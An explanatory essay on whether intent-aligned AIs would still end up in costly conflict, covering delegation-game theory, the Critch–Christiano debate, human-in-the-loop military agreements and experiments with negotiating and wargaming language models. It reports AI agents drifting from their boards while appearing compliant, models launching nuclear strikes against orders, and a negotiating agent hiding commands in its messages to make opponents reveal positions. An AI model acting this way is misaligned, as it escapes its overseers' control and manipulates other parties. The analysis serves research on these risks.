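Peace would be much easier to reach if each AI also cared about the other side. Suppose each AI values an outcome at its own side's payoff plus half of the other side's. A's AI then values war over the strait at 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65, the same as a split that gives A 30 and B 70 (30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65). B's AI would let A have up to 90, so the AIs could agree on any split that gives A between 30 and 90, a range of 60 instead of 20. But A's government expects 50 from a war and would not want its AI to settle for 30, so making that AI more faithful would mean removing its concern for B.

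In the arming game, faithfulness can even hurt both governments. An AI that cared equally about both states would always hold back, because holding back raises their combined payoff from 5 to 6 if the other state holds back, and from 2 to 5 if it arms. Two such AIs would earn each state 3, whereas two AIs that each cared only about their own government would both arm and earn each state 1.

### Cars and their passengers

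Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) built a general theory of such cases in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each principal hands every decision to an AI, and the AIs play against one another. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The cars' objectives are speed and comfort, while the passengers have preferences of their own.

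| Routes of the first and second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. They would have got 4 and 6 if the first car had taken the beach road. Alignment solves this problem, because if the cars shared their passengers' preferences, the first would never do worse by taking the beach road and the second would never do worse by taking the motorway.

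Alignment doesn't solve the arming game. Payoffs in that game range from 0 to 5, and with two perfectly aligned and rational AIs, each state gets 2 less than it would under mutual restraint, a loss of 40 per cent of the range. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this loss can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. For example, suppose each state gets 99 if both hold back and 1 if both arm, while a state that arms alone gets 100 and leaves its rival with 0. Arming gives a state 1 more whatever the other does, so both arm, and each gets 98 less than under mutual restraint, a loss of 98 per cent of the range.

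### Four measures

The theory separates four things that can go wrong and measures each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | How similar an AI's preferences are to its principal's, from opposite (0) to identical (1) |
| **Individual capability** | How much of the payoff within its reach an AI secures, given what the others do |
| **Collective alignment** | How close the AIs' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total payoff |
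| **Collective capability** | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the AIs manage to close |

The researchers convert all payoffs to a common scale before comparing them, because an AI could score outcomes on a scale ten times larger than its principal's and still want the same things. They also prove that any of the four measures can take any value regardless of the other three. Two AIs can therefore be perfectly faithful to their principals and highly capable individually, yet cooperate badly.

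Even AIs that want nearly the same thing can lose almost all they could have gained, as a version of the traveller's dilemma from economics shows. Suppose two AIs each choose a day, from 2 to 100, to end a truce. The truce lasts until the earlier of the two days and is worth 1 a day to each side, but if one AI ends it first, its side gains an extra 2 and the other side loses 2. If both plan to stop on day 100, each side gets 100, but either could get 101 by stopping on day 99. The other would then do better to stop on day 98, and so on. In the only equilibrium, both stop on day 2 and each side gets 2.

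The main theorem in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* limits how much the principals can lose. Put roughly, their average loss is at most

misalignment + r × (individual mistakes + (1 − C) × G) + correction.

Here C is collective capability, G is the AIs' average payoff in the best outcome minus their average payoff in the worst equilibrium, and r converts the AIs' payoffs into the principals'. The correction covers cases where no single r fits every pair of AI and principal. If the AIs have exactly their principals' payoffs and make no individual mistakes, the limit shrinks to (1 − C) × G. In the arming game, G is 2, so with faithful AIs each state may lose 2 on average if C is 0, but at most 0.2 if C is 0.9.

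Small individual mistakes can matter a great deal. In some games, perfectly rational agents always reach the ideal outcome, but agents that are even slightly less rational can end up with almost the worst one. Many games are less sensitive to small mistakes, but a crisis in which one misread signal can start a war may not be.

Perfect scores for alignment and capability still guarantee only a Pareto-efficient outcome for the principals, which may not be fair or have the highest total payoff. Even if each AI shares its principal's preferences exactly, those preferences don't determine how to weigh one principal's gains against another's. Two AIs with perfect scores would avoid a war over the strait, but they might give A either 50 or 70.

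### Testing the theory on random games

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random delegation games in batches of 25, with about ten possible outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, holding the other three at 0.9, and the principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily in such small games. The general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limit became less precise.

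In another test, they tried to estimate the four measures from records of play and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. The records don't show what better or worse play would have achieved if the agents always play equally well, or how well agents would do alone if they always play together. A's government could therefore test its AI thoroughly in isolation and still not know how well it would cooperate with B's.

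These results show that faithfulness is not enough in principle, but optimists have two replies. First, collective capability measures how well the AIs cooperated and does not predict how well very capable AIs will cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues note that agents with better means of cooperating, such as binding contracts, would no longer be in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. Second, the principals in the model cannot act, whereas a real government could ask its AI what was about to happen and tell it to stop.

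### The production web

Researchers argued at length in 2021 about whether aligned AIs would let their principals walk into a disaster. The argument began with Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells several stories in which humanity goes extinct without any single person or AI causing it.

In the main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Nearly all of them automate, because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until this "production web" can run without outside input. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with few records to audit. Meanwhile people receive cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments, so it is hard to show in court that the companies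 have harmed anyone. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies and cannot shut them down. The machines gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep the companies as customers. The ending is the same because competition to produce more leads to each step, whichever company takes it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off. If Critch is right, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, since another company would take its place.

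The story contains no war, and in its fastest version three automated organisations divide up the Earth to avoid fighting one another. The story is still an example of costly conflict because every board would prefer a slower race in which people survived.

### Would an aligned company warn its board?

In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano objected that the companies in the story are plainly misaligned. A company that served its shareholders, he argued, would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive, human or AI, would not tell the board what was happening. Critch's story sounded to him like a description of misalignment, because the companies' true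 objectives are opaque networks trained to produce successful business practices.

Christiano doubted that competition could force aligned companies to abandon people, because keeping people alive and comfortable would take only a small share of a fast-growing economy's resources. He estimated that an investor who saved 95 per cent of their income while everyone else saved 99 per cent would lose only about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold.

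But he conceded that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. He expected reasonably well-aligned AIs to have much the same coordination problems as people.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a nearly perfect system can be very different from a perfect one. If an AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting every one of a million independent decisions right is practically zero.

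Critch also described how competition could erode alignment. At first, an AI chief executive meets regularly with its board, which corrects any decisions it dislikes. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each competing company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop together. The company drifts away from what its owners want, even though the AI has followed its instructions throughout.

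Christiano thought this was still misalignment, because alignment research is meant to prevent an AI from keeping its board happy day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants. Another participant asked why the automated chief executives, who could presumably all see the problem, would not each propose a joint slowdown to their boards and then negotiate it with one another. Critch thought they could fail, because alignment does not make them good at making such deals.

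Another comment in the discussion shows how a small flaw can matter. Suppose two AIs each put a weight of 0.9 on human welfare and 0.1 on their own control of resources. Each can seize 20 units of resources from the other, which lowers human welfare by 2. An AI that does so gains 0.1 × 20 = 2 and loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so both do it. Neither ends up with more resources, and human welfare falls by 4. The commenter added that this would not happen with AIs designed to act in ways their overseers would approve of, since the overseers would not approve of the result.

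This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. If an AI counts as aligned only when it keeps its principal well informed about where events are heading, the AIs in Critch's companies are not aligned. The factual disagreement is whether ordinary commercial pressure would produce AIs that do keep their principals informed. Christiano is more convincing about the production web itself, because that disaster unfolds slowly enough for warnings to be useful, and the companies would lose little by heeding them. But Critch's account of how boards give up their meetings is plausible, and it matters more in a crisis that lasts minutes.

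### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman sided with Christiano, arguing that a few governments have the power to stop companies from causing such a disaster. When he wrote, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion output, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, their leaders would learn that everyone, including them, was about to die. There are few enough of these leaders to make a deal feasible.

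Shulman thought aligning each AI with its principal would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out.

Shulman thought the United States and China probably wouldn't wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he allowed that they might, even with aligned AI advisers. If those risks led to a war that the governments endorsed, more faithful AIs would not prevent it.

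### A war too fast to stop

Jesse Clifton then proposed a harder case for Shulman. It builds on one of Critch's stories, in which two countries each set up an AI system to detect attacks and retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In Clifton's version, nobody knowingly takes an enormous risk and the AIs are mostly intent-aligned:

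1. Leaders hand most military decisions to AIs because they wrongly believe that the AIs are extremely good at making them.
2. The AIs commit themselves to hair-trigger retaliation. They tell their leaders about this and convince them, in good faith, that it is the best strategy and will not lead to catastrophe.
3. Something triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to stop it, or they think their best hope is to leave the AIs in charge.
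4. The AIs bargain badly and remain unsure how determined the other side is, so they fight until humanity is extinct or civilisation cannot recover.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand so much control to such incompetent systems. If an AI were powerful enough for leaders to let it launch nuclear weapons without their direction, he would not expect it to be terrible at forecasting this danger. Bargaining could still end in mutual destruction, but it should not come as a surprise on average, because the AIs would have given their leaders well-calibrated estimates of the risk. (An AI's estimates are well calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 10 per cent likely happen about a tenth of the time.)

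Clifton was less sure that leaders would avoid trusting AIs that forecast poorly. Leaders might see that an AI was better than people at many other tasks and wrongly assume that it was better at forecasting too. Competition could make them deploy it before they had checked, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control once a war had begun, they might not want to, because they might think the AI would fight it better than they could.

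The strait example shows how accurate the forecasts would have to be. When war cost each side 10, A's AI did better by insisting on 68 whenever it thought B was more than 20 per cent likely to be soft. If war instead costs each side 1,000, insisting gains A 8 if B is soft and loses it 992 if B is hard, so insisting makes sense only if B is more than 99.2 per cent likely to be soft. An AI with accurate forecasts would almost never insist, which supports Shulman. But its forecasts have to be accurate even when the probabilities are close to 100 per cent. If it put the chance that B was soft at 99.9 per cent when the true figure was 95, it would insist, and war would follow one time in twenty.

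Shulman is right only if an AI good enough to win leaders' trust is also good at forecasting how a crisis with a rival's AI might end, and leaders listen to it. Clifton is right only if an AI is less skilled in such crises than its general ability suggests, and neither the AI nor its leaders have noticed. This could happen because an AI can get plenty of practice at planning supply routes or choosing targets, but almost none at real nuclear crises. Shulman's doubts are most convincing if leaders would have to give up control in a single, deliberate step, and less so if they give it up gradually, as Critch's boards do, with each step looking reasonable because the last one went well.

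### Two failures at once

The exchange left open exactly what has to go wrong for two aligned AIs to start a war that neither principal would endorse. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni took this up in the last part of their 2022 series, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). They conclude that unendorsed conflict between intent-aligned AIs requires both of the following:

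- **A failure of skill or understanding.** The AIs lack some ability that they need in order to cooperate, or they misunderstand what their principals want in a conflict.
- **A failure of consultation.** Asking the principals does not prevent the mistake.

A failure of skill could involve any of the causes of war that affect capable agents. A's AI might be unable to prove its strength without exposing a weakness, or it might commit to a demand before considering what B's AI regards as fair. In both cases it would be trying to serve its government, so better motives would not help.

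An AI can misunderstand its principal even if it bargains skilfully. Suppose A's AI counts only ships and money and puts A's losses from war at 10, but the government also cares about its sailors' lives and would put the losses at 40. The AI values war at 50 and rejects an offer of 45, which the government would have accepted because it values war at only 20.

Clifton and colleagues also distinguish such preferences about outcomes from preferences about how to make decisions. For example, a government might want to think for weeks or hear several advisers before adopting any policy on threats. An AI that knew the government's view of every possible outcome could still go wrong by settling that policy in a second.

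None of these mistakes need lead to war if the AI consults its principal first. An intent-aligned AI is trying to find out what its principal wants, so it should check before it does anything irreversible. This is the strongest reason to expect that alignment will prevent unendorsed wars. But consultation can fail in several ways:

- A missile may arrive before anyone can wake the head of government.
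- The government may have told its AI to stop asking, because a rival's AI did not have to wait for answers.
- The question may be too hard for the officials who have to answer it. If the AI says that an irrevocable threat is safe, they may have no way to check.
- The AI may already have talked the government into a war that it would once have rejected.

In Clifton's fast war scenario, the AIs consult their leaders about the hair-trigger commitments, but the consultation fails because the AIs and their leaders make the same mistake.

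War is less likely if it requires both an AI blunder and a failure of consultation, but the reduction is smaller than it may seem if the same conditions cause both failures. Suppose nine crises in ten are slow and the rest are fast. In a slow crisis, the AIs blunder 1 per cent of the time and consultation fails 5 per cent of the time. In a fast one, those rates rise to 10 per cent and 80 per cent.

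| | Share of crises | AIs blunder | Consultation fails | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow crisis** | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| **Fast crisis** | 10% | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| **All crises** | 100% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 0.85% |

The chance of war per crisis is about three and a half times the roughly 0.24 per cent that comes from multiplying the overall rates, 1.9 per cent and 12.5 per cent. Nearly all of this risk comes from fast crises. Slowing crises down would therefore help by giving the AIs more time to avoid mistakes and the governments more time to catch them.

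### Keeping a human in the decision

The American and Chinese presidents tried to preserve consultation in their understanding of November 2026. Lawder and Chiacu reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and said that competition between the two countries over AI would not affect it. If both sides kept to this, neither AI could start a major war by itself.

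Neither government has explained how the arrangement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent also spoke more broadly of human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, but if the understanding covers only major operations, two AIs could still escalate a dispute through many smaller ones. Neither wording specifies how much a human has to do. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve an AI's recommendation is involved, but could hardly catch a subtle mistake.

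Critch's post includes a version of the automatic war in which people carry out the retaliation. Each country orders a team to retaliate if its detection system reports an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, the team follows its orders, and everyone dies as before. The people could stop the war, but they have no independent way to learn that the report is false.

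A direct line to the other side could give them one. Two months before the November meeting, China and the United States had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). If A's system reported an attack, A's officers could call B's and ask. B's officers would deny it whether or not it was true, so the call would help only if B could offer proof, such as letting A see that B's ships were still in port.

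## What do experiments with language models show?

If aligned AIs would start wars that nobody wants only by handling disputes badly, it matters whether more capable AIs handle disputes better. Researchers have tested this by having language models negotiate, share resources and command simulated armies against one another. More capable models waste less when they bargain over contracts. But they have not been reliably more peaceful in games that reward betrayal or in simulated military crises, where the rules and the wording of the instructions often matter more than capability.

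### Haggling over bicycles and supply contracts

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. These agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a tenancy, a job or the sale of a chair. The chair negotiations were only about price. The others covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on issues that mattered less to them.

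In a competition between AI negotiating agents, all the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results reflect their instructions rather than capability. The agent with the best overall results was told to work out both sides' aims, limits and priorities before it started talking. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition. Agents with warm instructions reached deals more often than agents with cold instructions, but got less out of each deal. Dominant agents got more for themselves from the deals they made, but the two sides together got less. The agent that won the most for itself hid commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions.

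Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the model instead. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them, and the models did not consult them once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees then exchanged their goods as agreed in one of the Opus-only versions, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

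People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku, which suggests that the stronger model found worthwhile deals the weaker one missed. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle fetched $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. But a better price for one side is a worse price for the other, so these price differences are not evidence of less waste. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices or its chance of a sale. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had, which shows that an agent can negotiate smoothly and still buy something its owner does not need.

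Two sides can reach a deal and still miss some of what they could have gained. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured these gains in 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew how strong demand was for a product bargained with a seller over the quantity and the payment. The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, before subtracting any cost of delay.

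| | Weakest group of models | Strongest group of models |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the joint gain captured** | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| **Negotiations ending in a contract that loses money for one side** | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| **Average number of rounds** | 2.75 | 3.25 |

This is the best experimental support for the view that capable AIs will find efficient deals. Hidden information did not stop the models from agreeing, and the stronger ones wasted less and made fewer mistakes, though they took longer. Perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. When Liang and Xu counted each round of delay as a loss, delay used up between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gain. A rough calculation from the averages in the table suggests that the strongest models would lose their advantage if each extra round destroyed more than about 15 per cent of the remaining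 gain. Few delays in buying supplies would destroy that much, but a delay in the strait could if either side might strike first.

Which company developed a model was a better predictor of how it would divide the gain than how capable the model was. When both sides used the same model, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. This fits the Center on Long-Term Risk's worry that separately developed AIs will learn different ways to bargain. Yet the differences rarely prevented a deal, perhaps because an agent could always lower its demand, unlike an AI that had irrevocably committed itself to 70 per cent.

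*TERMS-Bench* (2026) gives another reason not to judge negotiators by how often they agree. It scored 13 agents on how much of the available surplus they extracted. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal 99.9 per cent of the time but scored only 0.52, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69. GPT-4o-mini came last, behind a simple program that made fixed concessions. A low score does not necessarily mean waste, because some of the surplus that an agent fails to extract may go to the other side.

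The same benchmark also tracked the agents' beliefs about the other side. Over ten rounds of negotiation, no frontier model's estimates became more accurate overall, and some became less accurate. The agents even did worse when the other side gave informative cues. AIs may be able to exchange far more words than human diplomats, but that will not remove private information unless they learn from what they read.

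### Free riders

A bargainer who refuses every deal gets nothing from the talks, but in a social dilemma such as the arming game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. Between January and March 2025, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues studied how language models behave in such a dilemma (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025).

Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents. When all seven shared one pool, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token it contributed, so it did best by contributing nothing. But if all seven contributed everything, each would end the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

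Each round, the agents could also choose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Members of the first group got another 20 tokens to spend on these. Including those tokens, each agent would get 52 per round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
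| **Llama-3.3-70B** | No | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | No | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | No | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | No | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | Yes | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | Yes | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | Yes | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the others. GPT-4o gained about two thirds of the possible 12 tokens, while o1-mini gained none. One of o1-mini's explanations was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also compares reasoning models with others, and its title describes a similar contrast.

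Across the three versions of o3-mini, the model contributed more but ended up with less as its reasoning effort rose. Punishment may explain this, because o3-mini also punished more often relative to rewarding at higher effort. Each time a player punishes another, the punisher loses 1 token and the target loses 3, so the group loses 4. A group can therefore contribute generously and still waste most of its gains by fighting over who has contributed enough.

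These results give reason not to assume that better reasoning brings cooperation, but they are weak evidence about how large the effect is. Most models played only five games, and o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini played one each. The models also differed in many ways besides reasoning. The agents could not talk, and each got a new label every round, which made it hard to build a reputation. They were also not told whether to pursue their own payoff or the group's.

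The contrast is less clear in newer models. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they use reasoning. This fits the finding in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that benchmark scores did not predict how much a model cooperated.

### Selfish models with contracts

A model that free-rides when no one is bound to cooperate may lack kindness rather than cooperative skill, and its principal may not want it to be kind. A better test of cooperative skill is whether selfish models cooperate once they have a way to do so safely.

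*CoopEval* tested four such means: repeating the game many times, giving players reputations, letting them delegate their decisions to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts with payments that depend on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best for capable models. Repetition worked much less well when players kept changing partners. These results favour the optimists, especially because the mechanisms worked better when agents were under evolutionary pressure to maximise their own payoffs.

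The arming game shows how a contract can work even if neither state cares about the other. Suppose both states agree that if only one of them arms, it must pay the other 3. Arming alone then earns 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 5, and holding back against an armed rival earns 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 0. Each state now gets 3 if it holds back, whatever the other does, and at most 2 if it arms. In an experiment, the software collects the payment automatically, but two rival states would need someone to collect it from the one that had just armed.

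Current models also adjust to their partner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a repeated game. Their average level of cooperation was 91.2 with partners who played generously and 17.7 with partners who tried to extort them. A good reputation raised it from 41.5 to 61.9, while the partner's displays of emotion had no overall effect. A principal should welcome this, because a rival cannot easily exploit such an AI. But it could lead to conflict if each side mistakes the other's idea of a fair demand for extortion.

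Language models can cooperate less when they see more of a game's history. In one game from *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time in both cases. These models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B's results varied widely across three runs. Still, the results show that a model that looks peaceful in a short test may not stay peaceful through a long dispute.

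### Copies and rivals

Many experiments have a model play against copies of itself, which could make AIs look more cooperative than they would be with a rival's system. A model that expects the other player to reason as it does may cooperate because it treats its own choice as a sign of what the other will choose.

Let p be the probability that A and B make the same choice in the arming game. Holding back is worth 3p to A, since A gets 3 if B also holds back and nothing if B arms. Arming is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Holding back is better if p is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. An AI that reasons this way would cooperate with a near copy and arm against a stranger, without caring about either. An AI that considers only what its own action will cause would arm against both.

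*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested 23 models in all 276 pairings, including each model with itself. The games included contributing to a common pool and dividing a dollar. Models cooperated more when they were more similar to each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation, in a set of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

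This is encouraging if rival governments buy their AIs from the same developer, but less so if each trains its own. Even identical AIs may stop behaving alike when they have different principals, secrets and instructions. Copies also don't always cooperate. The seven copies of o1-mini mostly free-rode on one another. In Payne's nuclear crisis simulation, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling (alerts and shows of force). Each pair played only once, so neither result is strong evidence of how a rematch would go.

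### Reading an opponent's program

Cooperation in program games depends on how well the players can read each other's programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first showing that language models can serve as approximate interpreters of such programs. Some programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so even a trivial difference can prevent cooperation. Language models could overcome this problem because they can ignore such differences.

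An approximate interpreter also makes mistakes. Suppose two AIs in the arming game both intend to hold back if the other will, and each correctly recognises this with probability 0.88, the accuracy of the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test. If their mistakes are independent, both hold back 77 per cent of the time, and one arms alone 21 per cent of the time. The average payoff falls only from 3 to about 2.87, because the state that arms alone gets 5. But in a real crisis, arming alone might provoke a war that leaves both sides much worse off.

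In the same research, models also wrote their own programs, and some of the deceptive ones were responses to prompts that encouraged deception. The results are evidence that models have some of the skills that program games require, but they do not show that models will use those skills to reach the efficient equilibrium.

### One attack ends the game

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied a simple military version of the arming game. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. They rank the four possible outcomes the same way the two states do in the arming game. Any attack ends the game, so the victim cannot retaliate later.

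The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini. Each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320 games.

| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| **Two agents that don't know how long the game will last** | 65% |
| **The same, but they can send each other messages** | 42.5% |
| **The same, without messages, but with three agents** | 81.3% |
| **Two agents that know there are exactly ten periods** | 100% |

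Sound reasoning helps explain the last row. No periods follow the tenth, so the agents have no future peace to protect and both should attack. Expecting this, both should also attack in the ninth, and so on back to the first, as in the traveller's dilemma. The models often gave this argument, although they kept the peace for an average of 1.7 periods before attacking. Understanding the game better led them towards an outcome that was worse for both, as in the original arming game.

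There was less war when agents could send messages, which Chupilkin attributes to signalling and reciprocity. But nearly all the wars began in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from the changed instructions, or from the expectation of being able to talk, rather than from anything the agents said.

The game also didn't let players make binding agreements, the optimists' main remedy for conflict, so it tests how models behave without them. And the prompt ranked the outcomes without specifying whether mutual attack was slightly worse than peace or catastrophic, which an AI deciding whether to fight over the strait would need to know.

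### Simulated nuclear crises

In an early military simulation, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models much weaker than today's, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all of them tended to escalate at first. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear ones. The same review reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including o1 and o3-mini, and found that better reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic actions. Some models violated orders by launching nuclear strikes.

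Payne's 21 games used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and gave each a memory of its opponent's past actions. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which could destroy the other country.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or went further | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
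|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor gesture to complete surrender. The most conciliatory action they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Threats rarely worked. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Threats may continue even if they fail this often, since the threatener in the earlier example still made a small profit when three quarters of its targets refused to pay.

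In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained. It typically went no further than a show of nuclear force, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override that training. Outsiders cannot confirm this explanation, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

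If Payne is right, restraint learned in training is an unreliable basis for peace, because it can fail when the stakes rise and can tempt rivals to attack. Opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would probably hold back, and took advantage of its restraint. A government whose AI lost every crisis this way would look for a tougher one. An AI skilled at cooperation would need to protect its principal's interests while finding an outcome that both sides preferred to war.

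### Was there any deal to find?

Payne's rules left little room for such an outcome. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory from the other, in proportion to how much more aggressive its action was, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, and both could destroy themselves, but neither side could get a binding promise in return for a concession. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weaker evidence against peace by default than it first appears. The dispute over the strait, by contrast, has settlements that both sides prefer to war.

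The prompts also encouraged boldness. They described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and one storyline included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. All three models received the same descriptions and still behaved differently, so the prompts cannot fully explain their behavior. But the prompts may have made all the models more aggressive than neutral instructions would have.

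The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects to the simulated accidents in Payne's war games. The accidents could only make an action more aggressive, by up to three steps, and they happened 46 times in 21 games. Two of the three full nuclear wars happened because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's actions. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. Payne reports this too, but includes the accidents in each model's totals.

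The critic adds that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 per cent of its actions. Both this and the figure of 95 per cent of games can be right, because the two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice independently had an 11 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 97 per cent of games would include at least one. Even a low rate per decision is dangerous in a crisis with many decisions, because a single strike could start a war.

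In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, wargaming researchers Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026) offer an explanation for the escalation itself. They point out that the best-known books on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public statements, because deterrence depends on it. A model that learned from these books and statements would have a distorted picture of how leaders make decisions.

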